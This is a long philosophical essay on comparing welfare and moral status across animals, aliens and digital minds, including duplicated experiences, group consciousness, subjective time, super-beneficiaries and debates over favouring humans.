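Even if there is a common scale, behaviour may not show where a creature is on it. Two animals may act differently because one is worse off, or because they express the same welfare differently. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Making Animal Welfare Comparisons* explains that researchers deal with this by making a "similarity assumption", for instance that the two animals have similar ranges of possible welfare. This assumption is reasonable for two hens. It has some support for a hen and a human, because they share ancestry and have broadly similar nervous systems, but almost no support for a human and the silicon alien.

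Fischer and Sebo worry that welfare proxies drawn from animals may not carry over to a mind made of something else. If the animals we know have feelings, those feelings evolved together with learning and care for the young, so finding those traits in an animal is some evidence of feelings. But a programmer could quickly give a robot reversal learning, and we would learn very little from it about what the robot can feel.

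Intensity is even harder to read from a machine's behaviour. Many artificial systems learn by maximising a numerical reward. If an engineer multiplies every reward and penalty by ten, the system's best course of action stays the same. If such a system had feelings whose strength depended on the size of these numbers, its pains could become ten times as bad with no change in its best course of action.

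The alien is perhaps an easier case than the robot, because if it evolved, any feelings it has probably served a function, such as keeping it away from danger. But most of the project's proxies would be hard to apply. The explorers could record planning and communication but would have to leave the emotional proxies blank. If they counted blanks against the alien, as the project does with animals, they would give it a narrow welfare range partly because they didn't know what its emotions would look like.

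The alien might also suffer in ways that aren't on anyone's list of harms. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) use "alien harms" for harms that we can't undergo or imagine undergoing. Their example is Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a fictional company builds from scans of thousands of people. The company could watch for states that go with pain in humans, but Emma spends much of her training in states well outside the normal human range, so the company can't be sure that she isn't suffering. Bradley and Saad compare this with Nagel's bat. If we can understand the idea of senses radically unlike ours, we can also understand the idea of suffering radically unlike ours. They note that there might be alien benefits too.

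A hedonist might reply that any harm to an alien, however strange, is bad to some degree and so belongs somewhere on the same scale as toothache. But we may still be unable to tell where on the scale it belongs. Suppose the drill's vibrations drown out the signals that the alien exchanges with others of its kind, and that this is the worst thing that can happen to it. Because the explorers see an undamaged creature sitting still, they enter zero for the share of its range lost. The total is then zero, even if they have estimated its range perfectly.

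They could partly correct this by letting the alien choose. If it moves towards falling rocks to get away from the vibrations, they have some evidence that the vibrations are worse for it than a cracked shell. With enough choices, they could rank the alien's harms, and perhaps even estimate how much worse one is than another, without being able to imagine any of them. But they would still not know how strongly the alien feels these harms compared with how strongly we feel ours, because an alien that felt everything a hundred times more faintly might make all the same choices.

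## Copies, groups and very large minds

We can work out what a year out of cages is worth to 1,000 hens by multiplying the hourly benefit to one hen by the number of hens and the number of hours in a year. This is easy because each hen has one body and presumably one subject of experience, and an hour contains about as much experience for one hen as for another. But a computer program can run on several machines at once, an octopus may not be a single subject, and a digital mind might have a lifetime of experience in an afternoon.

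### Two copies of one pain

Suppose the company that built Emma, the emulated brain, runs her on two computers. Both start in the same state and receive the same inputs, so they continue to run identically. Emma is now in pain on both, and on one computer alone that pain would reduce welfare by 10 units. Is the total loss 20 units or 10?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication. If Unification were true, torturing a man would add no pain to the world as long as an exact copy of his brain state existed somewhere else. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, and Unification would imply that nobody could ever cause any pain.

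An internet mailing list contributor who signs himself Bruno calls this wishful thinking, because wanting our actions to matter isn't evidence that they do. Bostrom can reply that it is fair to appeal to ethical consequences, because they are part of what gives the question of how many experiences there are its meaning. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on ethics. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will by chance get a false reading of 3.1. We can trust our reading because, if the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1. If identical experiences merged into one, there would presumably be as many experiences of one reading as of the other, whatever the true temperature, and we couldn't infer the temperature from our measurement.

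Zuboff was the only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without crossing the table at any point. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there were two streams of experience throughout, however we describe the swap. How many people there are is a separate question, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

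That separate question matters if the company deletes one of the two Emmas. Half of the experience they would have had is lost, but her memories and plans survive in the other copy. Someone who thinks death is bad because it prevents good experiences will count all of that lost experience, while someone who thinks it is bad because it ends a person may not consider the deletion a death.

Even if we accept Duplication, counting minds is harder than counting machines. Bostrom imagines sliding a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component of a computer that runs a conscious mind, then pulling the halves apart. He thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs. But the same current still flows, so any pain would double without any change in what the circuits are doing. That is hard to believe, though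 it is also hard to find a better starting point for the second experience. If engineers instead gave every chip a twin and joined their outputs after each step, Bostrom thinks there would still be only one experience. He argues that some cases between these two, such as those with unreliable components, can produce a fractional number of experiences. If Emma's computer produced one and a half, her 10-unit pain would presumably count as 15.

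### One animal, several subjects

An octopus raises the opposite problem, because one body might contain several subjects. In *The octopus and the unity of consciousness*, Carls-Diamante (2017) argues that the octopus's nervous system is so decentralised that its consciousness may lack the unity philosophers usually treat as normal. In *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, Carls-Diamante (2022) points out that even a severed arm shows some behaviours. Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that we should at least consider that an octopus has several selves, one for the central brain and one for each arm.

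If he is right, the lasting signals that Crook recorded in injured arms matter more, because they might be painful without reaching the brain.

If an octopus's central brain and eight arms were nine separate subjects, they would not necessarily have nine times the welfare of one. An arm presumably can't remember yesterday's injury or dread the next. If each arm had a twentieth of the central brain's welfare range, all eight together would add 40 per cent. A scattered nervous system could also produce a single experience, provided its parts exchange enough information.

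### A conscious nation

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, invents two alien species to make this last point. Supersquids keep most of their brains in their thousand limbs, which communicate by light. They can detach the limbs and send them roving across the sea while their thinking continues as before. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, take jobs on Earth and enjoy Shakespeare, but what they do results from the interactions of ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps. Both species talk and act much as we do, and Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should accept that both are conscious. He then applies the same standards to a country:

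1. If materialism is true, a being is conscious because its matter is organised in the right way.
2. The right kind of organisation is probably one that rabbits share with intelligent aliens, such as complex information processing that guides flexible, goal-directed behaviour.
3. It makes no difference if there are gaps between the parts, or if the parts have minds of their own.
4. The United States is organised in this way at least as much as a rabbit is.
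5. Therefore, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

The fourth premise is more plausible than it sounds. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. The eyes of 300 million Americans contain about 30,000 trillion light-sensitive cells, and if 1/300 of the stimulation those cells receive counts as information from other people, Americans have about as many links to one another as a brain has connections. The country also pursues goals, retaliates when attacked, counts its own members in a census and tells other countries its opinion of them.

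Most objections are to the third premise. Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing that feels pain has parts that can feel pain separately. Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness implies that when one system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that, on this theory, one extra postal ballot in a large and complicated enough election could make every voter lose consciousness without any change in their behaviour. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (Kammerer 2015) offers materialists another principle for avoiding the conclusion. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that this principle seems ad hoc, may not exclude real groups of people, and makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on the internal structure of its members.

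Chalmers has suggested a more promising objection, though without endorsing it. A nation's clever behaviour may come mostly from its clever citizens and only slightly from the connections between them. Neurons aren't clever, so a brain's clever behaviour comes almost entirely from the connections. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mainly from one part of the rabbit, its visual system, which passes on the result. This shows that a conscious being's abilities can depend heavily on those of its parts, but not that they can depend on them as heavily as a nation's depend on its citizens'. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe that nations are conscious or a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind.

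Even if the United States is conscious, the argument gives no reason to think that its experiences feel good or bad. It might be like a philosophical Vulcan, which is conscious but feels no pleasure or pain. Or it might suffer from something its citizens enjoy, such as a long holiday when people exchange little information. Until someone has evidence about this, the nation's possible welfare can't guide any decision.

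### When subjects overlap

If a group and its members can both feel, it seems we should count both. Schwitzgebel asks about experiences that a nation would have in addition to those of its citizens, so any pain the nation felt would add to theirs. The members could still matter far more than the group. If each of an anthead's ten million insects had even a thousandth of Rethink Priorities' 2023 median welfare range for a black soldier fly, their combined range would be 130 times a human's. Anyone treating an injured anthead would need to know how the insects were doing, and the anthead's own account of how it felt might hardly matter.

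Two subjects might also share a single experience, a possibility that Bostrom mentions but sets aside. Suppose surgeons join two women's brains so that they share one toothache, which lowers each woman's welfare by 10 units. A stranger has a pain that lowers his welfare by 15 units, and there is only one dose of painkiller, which could end either pain. If we count sufferers, the women should get the dose because they lose 20 units between them, but if we count experiences, the stranger should get it because the shared toothache counts only once, as 10 units.

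Equal consideration seems to favour counting sufferers, since each woman has her own interest in relief, and leaving one out would give her interest no weight. But this method can overcount. Your brain minus any one neuron would probably be enough for nearly the same headache. If each of these overlapping parts of your brain were a separate subject, your headache would have billions of sufferers. Counting experiences avoids this result. To count sufferers, we would first need a reason to treat the two women as two subjects and you as only one.

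### Fast minds and long hours

A light that flickers more than about 60 times a second looks steady to a human. The pied flycatcher, a small songbird, can see flicker at up to about 146 flashes a second, and honeybees, dragonflies and flies can see it at 200 to 350. *The Subjective Experience of Time* gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally. If a fly lives through five moments to our one, perhaps an hour of its pain should count as five hours of ours. Electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than neurons, so for digital minds the multiplier might be enormous.

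Flicker tests measure how fast an animal processes what it sees, which may not determine how long an hour feels to it. Felt duration also differs from how long someone judges an experience to have lasted, as Mogensen explains in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. A woman who has been in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five. If subjective time matters, it must be because of how the pain feels while it lasts. Mogensen argues that even felt duration doesn't matter in itself, and he tests this claim against two theories of what felt duration is.

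On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to what is happening around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because thoughts speed up during it. The theory would also be hard to apply to very different minds, because there may be no common unit for measuring how much they think. He compares this to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

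The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. There is some evidence for frames, since people sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards under steady light, as wheels do in films. But it isn't obvious why dividing an hour of pain into more frames should make it worse. If only the number of frames mattered, and a mind with continuous experience had one long frame between sleeps, eight hours of agony would be no worse for that mind than one second.

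Perhaps each frame is a brief burst of pain followed by a gap of unconsciousness, and a faster mind spends more of the hour in pain. Mogensen points out that this increase is limited. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing every gap multiplies the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. With bursts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 20, that is about 1.7, far below a million. The hour would also be worse only because more clock time was painful, so clock time would still be what mattered.

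Many people reject this conclusion because of cases like Simone's. Tiny probes record everything her nervous system does from birth to death, and computers later replay the recording, sometimes over decades and sometimes in under an hour. If simulations can be conscious, every run contains the same experiences in the same order, and Simone can't tell which run she is in. Her joys and pains therefore seem to be worth the same at any speed.

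Mogensen replies that "can't tell the difference" depends on how we match the moments of one run with those of another. If we match them by the clock, the runs differ greatly, since one Simone is a baby when the other is forty. If we match them by subjective time, we have assumed that subjective time is what counts. We also can't say that two runs are equally good or bad whenever *some* matching hides the difference. A mind with almost no memory might feel an unchanging pain for one second and then cease to exist, while another such mind feels it for two seconds. Every moment of the first matches a moment of the second, but the second surely suffers more.

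This example is convincing because nothing happens except the pain. With richer minds, measuring pain by clock time also gives strange results. Antheads think about ten times more slowly than humans. Suppose an anthead and a human each break a leg and go through the same pains, worries and relief, which takes the human an hour and the anthead ten. By the clock, the anthead's injury is ten times as bad, although both patients would describe it in the same words. Mogensen has shown that we lack a good theory of why felt duration would matter, but few people would give the anthead the only painkiller just because its pain lasts longer by the clock. For a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours, estimates of how bad an hour of pain is could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on whether we use clock time or felt duration.

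### The utility monster

Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain enormously more welfare from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require giving such a monster everything, and he thought this counted against the theory. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but he noted that a large enough population could have the same effect.

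Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that advanced technology could produce super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish this efficiency from having a higher moral status than humans. One possible source of it is that digital minds might need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also have stronger pleasures than ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal affects reproduction as much. An engineer could design a mind without this imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the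 engineer could also build a mind whose main desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

It takes several premises to get from equal consideration to giving these beings nearly everything:

1. Equal interests matter equally, whoever has them.
2. Larger interests matter more in proportion to their size, and the interests of different beings add up.
3. We should distribute resources in whatever way produces the largest total, and nobody has a prior claim to any of them.
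4. Super-beneficiaries gain more welfare from each extra unit of resources than humans would, however much they already have.
5. Therefore, super-beneficiaries should get everything except what humans need in order to be useful to them.

Only the first premise is the principle of equal consideration. The fourth is about the next unit of resources, and a single being might stop satisfying it after receiving enough of them. Suppose a digital mind gains 100 units of welfare from its first unit of resources, 50 from its second, 33 from its third and so on. It would gain only about 9 from the eleventh, so a starving human who would gain 10 should get that one. But if we can run another copy of the mind, the next unit can go to the copy, which would gain 100. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish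 between one being that outweighs a human and a crowd that does. The objection is fair, and the usual ways of resisting the conclusion work differently in the two cases.

Priority for the worse off changes the second premise and gives some protection against a single monster. Suppose we again divide each benefit by the recipient's current welfare. A monster at 1,000 that would gain 100 has a claim of 0.1, and a human at 20 who would gain 1 has a claim of 0.05. The monster's claim is stronger at first, but the two are equal by the time its welfare reaches 2,000. But a crowd of digital minds could be worse off than we are. Companies routinely replace old software, and Shulman and Bostrom think doing the same with digital minds could produce huge numbers of very short lives. If dying after an hour is a great misfortune for a being that could have lived for centuries, priority for the worse off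 favours the crowd.

One can also deny the fourth premise by arguing that no mind's welfare range could be so much wider than ours. Pleasures beyond human limits are speculative, and if Mogensen is right, running a mind faster doesn't multiply its welfare. The strength of desires, like that of feelings, is hard to compare between minds. But these arguments don't address the case of a great many minds that have ordinary welfare ranges and cost very little to run.

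Rights and fair shares are a better defence, because they limit the third premise. Many people think that duty doesn't require giving away all your property, and that taking someone else's to do good is usually wrong. On that view, the monster can't claim your house. But Shulman and Bostrom show that ordinary ideas of equality cause problems even when nobody's property is taken. Suppose a state has 1,000 units to pay out as a basic income, and its 1,000 human citizens need one unit each to survive. If 99,000 digital citizens join them, an equal share is 0.01 units, which may be plenty for a program but is a hundredth of what a human needs. The digital citizens could also outvote the humans 99 to 1.

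Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. We would probably limit births, or make parents put up enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves before an election, we might make all the copies share one vote. Rules that would be fair among humans could also be fair for digital minds, and they would stop anyone from gaining power by multiplying. They work best if they are in force before the copying starts, because a copy that already exists didn't choose to be one of a thousand and could reasonably object to having such a small share.

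A simple utilitarian would give super-beneficiaries everything, even if humanity perished as a result. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By utilitarian standards, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might still get over 90 per cent of what they could want, because digital minds would have made the world vastly richer. The 90 per cent figure depends entirely on that growth. In today's economy, 0.01 per cent of resources would support fewer than a million people at the present average standard of living. It is also unclear why a strict utilitarian would keep to the bargain once humans could no longer enforce it.

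Even if we reject the wholesale transfer, the super-beneficiary still seems to have the better claim in some smaller cases. When there was one antidote, the diver got it because he had 400 units to lose and the octopus had 10. Now suppose a rescuer can save either the diver or a digital mind with 16,000 units to lose. The digital mind has 40 times as much to lose as the diver, just as the diver had 40 times as much to lose as the octopus. To save the diver anyway, the rescuer would need a reason that doesn't depend on how much each has to lose.

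## Whether being human is a reason in itself

The rescuer could say that the diver is a human being. She might mean that humans have a higher moral status than digital minds, in which case anyone who came along ought to save him. Or she might mean that she is human too and may put her own kind first. According to *Our Fellow Creatures* (McMahan, 2005), moral status gives *agent-neutral* reasons, which can apply to anyone, while a special relation, such as being someone's mother, gives *agent-relative* reasons, which apply only to those in the relation.

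A Martian rescuer would share only the first kind of reason, and another digital mind might have a reason of the second kind to save its fellow digital mind instead. Whichever kind of reason it is, the digital mind has 40 times as much to lose, so being human would have to multiply the diver's claim by more than 40 to outweigh it.

### Williams on the human point of view

*The Human Prejudice*, a lecture the philosopher Bernard Williams gave shortly before his death in 2003, defends the claim about partiality and rejects the usual grounds for the claim about status. Williams begins with the Renaissance, when nearly everyone assumed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Petrarch's followers thought it was very high. Luther thought humans were wretchedly fallen, but also that their fall was of the greatest concern to God. Someone today who feels insignificant because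 the universe is so large still assumes there is a cosmic scale of importance, and puts humans near the bottom. Williams thinks there is no such scale, because the universe has no point of view from which human life could be important or unimportant.

From this he argues roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is important from a cosmic point of view, because there is no such point of view.
2. So when we put humans ahead of other creatures, we need mean only that humans matter more *to us*.
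3. "It's a human being" already works as a reason in our moral thinking, without any further claim to support it.
4. The properties that critics want to use instead, such as self-awareness, have no deeper support.
5. So the lack of further support doesn't show that favouring humans is a mere prejudice.

Williams supports the third premise with the example of a burning building. When we hear that people are trapped inside, we send help at once, without asking how rational or self-aware they are. He contrasts this with racism. Racists have seldom treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason, and when they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't usually defend their preference this way. They could mention language and literature, but Williams can't see what these have to do with eating other animals and not one another.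 He adds that insects would rank high if we were judging what evolution has achieved.

The fourth premise is aimed at Singer, who thinks that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because of capacities such as self-awareness and autonomy. Williams asks why those capacities should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, Williams says, the critic is imagining that our talents are "being cheered on by the universe".

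### Whether the argument would also protect a racist

Williams admits that the contrast with racism doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. In a 2010 reply, Julian Savulescu objects that the contrast is accidental, since racists could treat race as a reason in itself, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that he was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they have to work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it means the contrast can justify little, because a racist who gave up his false claims about intelligence and said only "he's one of us" would still be a racist.

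A racist could also use the rest of Williams's argument. He might say that white people matter more to him, and that his critics' belief in equality has no cosmic support either. So Williams needs a way to condemn the racist without also condemning the human prejudice.

Williams thinks we can criticise a loyalty from within human life, by pointing to the lies and violence that go with it. He accepts that critics of speciesism often make valid criticisms of this kind about particular ways of treating animals. He also thinks that oppressed humans can speak for themselves, so anyone who asks only how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With other animals, he says, how we should treat them is the only question there could be, because they can't ask for a justification or understand one.

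This second answer doesn't help the explorers much. The silicon alien has a grammar and may be able to argue, and Williams says that someone who wondered only how to treat such visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem. The answer is also a weak ground for discounting an octopus, because a baby can't ask for a justification either, and nobody concludes that a baby is owed less.

### What "human" means

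Savulescu's main complaint is that species membership is arbitrary. He says that being human means being able to interbreed with certain creatures or having certain chromosomes, and that neither fact matters morally. Pain, by contrast, gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care about it.

Williams would not have accepted the last point. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. Savulescu replies that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care for them. According to Grau, this oversimplifies Williams's view. Williams counted loyalties and patterns of emotion among a person's motives, and reflection and imagination can change these, so an indifferent parent may well have a reason to care. Grau adds that Savulescu could be right about reasons and still not refute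 Williams, because if some reasons are independent of our motives, a reason to care about human beings might be one of them. Savulescu would still have to explain why pain gives us such a reason and being human doesn't.

He tries to do so with a thought experiment. Suppose we discovered that half of the people around us were made of silicon, not carbon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, which Savulescu takes to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that we care about the ordinary idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours.

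Grau's answer defends Williams against the objection about chromosomes, but it makes the boundary harder to find, because a boundary based on a shared way of life can move, unlike one between species. The neighbours presumably count as human because they look like us, grew up among us and live as we do. The explorers' alien is made of the same stuff as the neighbours, but none of this is true of it. If it settled on Earth, learned our languages and raised its young here, it is unclear how many generations would have to pass before its descendants counted as human in the way the neighbours do.

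Savulescu also argues that because we disconnect the feeding tubes of some patients with catastrophic brain damage, we must value persons and not humans as such. Grau doubts that removing a tube shows that we place no value on the patient's life, and he cites counterevidence. The philosopher Cora Diamond points out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or suffer, so respect for its present capacities can't be what stops us. In another example, Elizabeth Anderson says that a child has a right to learn a language but a chimpanzee does not, even if it is clever enough to learn one.

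McMahan grants that views like his have trouble justifying our funeral customs, but asks whether this is evidence against the views or a reason to reconsider the customs. Diamond's example seems to show that being human affects how we think someone should be treated, whatever their abilities. It doesn't show that an animal's pain counts for less. People also bury their dogs and would be horrified to eat them, and Diamond herself thinks we underrate what we owe to animals.

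### The observer who feels everything

Many utilitarians explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and is equally moved by all of it. Thinking about this observer is supposed to correct for the way our own sympathy fades with distance. Williams thinks that feeling every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who took the experience as a guide to action would annihilate the planet.

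Singer and Savulescu both reply that the observer would also feel the world's happiness, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect him to want the planet destroyed. Grau thinks they have missed the point. He argues that any observer remotely like us would be in such torment that the pleasures would be little consolation, and that we should hesitate to take moral guidance from someone who could hardly stay sane.

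But Singer doesn't need the observer. Equal consideration is a principle about how much interests matter, and people can follow it without feeling what everyone else feels. A medic who treats the worst injuries first doesn't have to feel her patients' pain, and would probably do her job badly if she did. Williams is right that nobody could care equally about all the suffering in the world and stay sane, but people can be fair to those they don't particularly care about.

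### The well-meaning aliens

Williams ends by imagining a series of visitors from space. Some are benevolent but disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with us. Others are pleasant to look at and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our customs. Humans divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters' slogan is "Defend humanity". Williams thinks we would understand the slogan at once, because loyalty to our species is an idea we already use. We have had no reason to spell it out, since no other creature on Earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own.

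In the final version, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens conclude that we will never change and that this part of the universe won't improve until someone removes us. If moral principles are the same for all rational beings and leave no room for loyalty to our own kind, Williams can't see how the collaborators could be sure that their wish to survive wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

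Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever reach this conclusion. But if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject the instinct to side with our own species and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu says that self-interest could make it rational for us to resist, even against our moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether someone who believes in universal principles could *morally* justify resisting.

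Someone who believes in universal principles can do so, provided that she isn't a utilitarian. If it is wrong to kill the innocent to bring about a better world, then the aliens are acting wrongly, and their victims may defend themselves whether or not they are human. If the same aliens decided to remove a gentle species on another planet, its members would be just as entitled to resist, and a human who helped them would not be a traitor. Williams's case is so persuasive partly because the aliens are attacking us, so it is weak evidence about whether we may favour humans when there is no attack. The choice between the diver and the digital mind is a better test, because both are in danger, the rescuer threatened neither, and she can save only one.

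### What kind of relation justifies partiality

McMahan wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams but learned Williams's reasons for dismissing vegetarianism only from this lecture. In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, he calls the lecture "a profound disappointment". He agrees that special relations can give us reasons, but complains that Williams never asks how important the relation between fellow humans is.

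Relations differ greatly in how much reason they give us to favour someone. Parents have very strong reasons to favour their children. In McMahan's view, citizens have hardly more reason to help each other than to help foreigners. Being a fellow member of the animal kingdom gives no reason at all, and most people now think it pernicious to favour one's own race. McMahan thinks belonging to the same species is close to belonging to the same race. It isn't a personal relation, since the rescuer has never met the diver. Nor does it consist in shared values, because humans with the most severe cognitive disabilities don't share our values any more than animals do. What remains is ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, and McMahan can't see why these should matter in themselves.

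Friends have a reason to favour each other because of their shared history, such as help they have given and secrets they have kept. Much the same is true of family, since parents owe as much to an adopted child as to a biological one. But if the reason is shared history, it won't always be a reason to favour humans. Suppose the silicon alien has served on the explorers' ship for ten years and has twice saved the medic's life, and the collapse injures both the alien and a human stowaway nobody has met. Loyalty gives the medic a reason to treat the alien first.

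Defenders of partiality can reply that species is more than a biological class. Qi, in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, treats it as a *thick* concept, one that evaluates as well as describes, as "cruel" does. He concludes that we have special obligations to other humans, but that these don't justify always counting their interests above the comparable interests of animals. Grau makes the similarly modest claim that being human can be one of the things that count morally, and leaves open when it counts and by how much. He also accepts that an animal could sometimes have a status equal to or higher than a human's.

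A modest partiality toward humans would settle close calls. If the diver and the octopus were in equal pain and there was one dose of painkiller, the rescuer could give it to the diver instead of choosing at random. But it wouldn't justify choosing the diver over the digital mind. If she gave the diver's 400 units an extra 10 per cent because he is human, his claim would rise to 440, against the digital mind's 16,000. Even if she gave them five times their normal weight, it would reach only 2,000. Some people would let a mother save her own child even if a stranger would lose forty times as much, but hardly anyone thinks we may do this for a person just because he comes from the same country.

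McMahan also considers the defence that loyalty to our species is useful because it makes people protect its weakest members. He answers that the same loyalty leads us to treat animals as mere means to our ends. The animals who suffer from this far outnumber the severely disabled humans who benefit, so he doubts that the loyalty does more good than harm.

### Rescue and harm

Even strong partiality has limits. McMahan points out that a parent has a much stronger reason to protect her own child than to protect a stranger, but it doesn't follow that her reason not to kill the stranger is weak. She may give her daughter the only dose of a medicine if nobody owns it, but she may not cut out another child's kidney to save her daughter.

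The medic is in the same position. If the crew member and the alien have equal injuries, partiality might allow her to treat the crew member first. Now suppose the alien is healthy, and she could cure the crew member by draining a fluid that the alien needs. The losses may be the same size as before, but she would now be harming the alien rather than failing to help it. If partiality towards humans works like partiality towards one's children, it does not allow her to do this. Nor would it allow the explorers to drill through the alien's home to get minerals for humans, or justify farming octopuses.

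In *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, a review of McMahan's book on killing, Kumar argues that species can affect whom we may kill, and that there are more plausible ways to understand its relevance than McMahan allows. Anyone who agrees needs to appeal to something unlike the bond between parent and child, since that bond doesn't weaken the parent's duty not to kill strangers. The obvious alternative is that humans have a higher status.

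### Status for every human

Many arguments for giving all humans a higher status appeal to the nature of our kind. Humans are by nature rational, the argument goes, so even a human who will never reason has the status of a rational being. Martians would have to respect that status as much as we would. McMahan answers with an example about original sin. Suppose all humans are born sinful and deserve to go to Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God accidentally leaves the sin out of one woman, who has never heard of Jesus. If we should judge people by what is normal for their kind, she deserves Hell too. A just God would surely look at what she is actually like. We find the argument attractive when it raises someone's status, but the same reasoning can also lower it.

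In *Humanism*, Setiya claims that we have reasons to care about human beings that we don't have to care about other animals (partiality), and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack (status). On his view, people born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth whatever they can do, which is the view's great advantage over theories based on capacities. Since it includes rights, it could also explain why we may not do to these people what we do to animals.

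We can test this view by asking who must respect the rights. Suppose a Martian wants to experiment on a man whose mental capacities have never exceeded a dog's. If only other humans must respect the man's rights, those rights give the Martian no reason to leave him alone. The Martian might still have to spare him out of respect for the people who love him, and McMahan notes that we spare other people's pets for much the same reason. But most of us would think the Martian wronged the man himself.

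If the rights bind Martians too, being human has to matter from their point of view, and we should expect them to ask why. A humanist could say that being Martian matters in the same way, so we owe equal respect to a Martian with a severe disability. That seems right. But the principle would then cover the members of any kind whose normal members are rational, rather than only humans, and the story about original sin would apply to it.

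If being human is only one way to have these rights, the silicon alien might have them because it can reason. The humanist would then need to explain why being human and being able to reason, which are very different facts, lead to exactly the same rights. If only humans can have these rights, the alien has fewer rights than a newborn baby for a reason unrelated to its mind, even though it is as thoughtful as any of us.

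### Beings that could have been persons

Kagan's modal personism avoids that result. A rational, self-conscious alien is a person and has a person's moral status, whatever its species. An alien that suffered brain damage before it could develop those abilities could have been a person, so it has a higher status than an animal with the same capacities.

The view is less reliable for humans with severe cognitive disabilities. It may leave out people who never had the necessary genes, and Kagan's intuition is that they would then have no higher status than an animal with a similar mind. Two people with the same disability could therefore differ in status because an accident caused one disability and a mutation caused the other. Their families would find that hard to understand, and Setiya's view is clearly better on this point.

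In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan argues that the view may cover even fewer people than this. He believes that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human body. If so, you were never a foetus that wasn't yet conscious, and nothing that happened to that foetus happened to you. Most severe cognitive disabilities begin before consciousness does. McMahan thinks that in those cases nobody had the potential to become a person and then lost it.

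He also raises a problem that doesn't depend on his theory of identity. Kagan's official definition covers those who could have been persons but no longer can be, and excludes those who still can. It therefore includes a baby born without the upper part of its brain but not a healthy baby. Kagan can say that the healthy baby's greater mental capacities make up for this. But it would be very odd if having lost the chance to become a person raised a being's status when still having that chance did not.

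If we include everyone who could still become a person, a foetus late in pregnancy might have a higher status than an adult with a severe disability, because the foetus is much closer to being a person than the adult will ever be. A late abortion might then be worse than killing the adult. McMahan also imagines inserting genes into a dog that make its brain grow new tissue until, after several years, it is a person. If that became possible, ordinary dogs would arguably be potential persons, and so would octopuses if a similar treatment worked on them. Their status would have risen because of work done in a laboratory, although the animals themselves had not changed.

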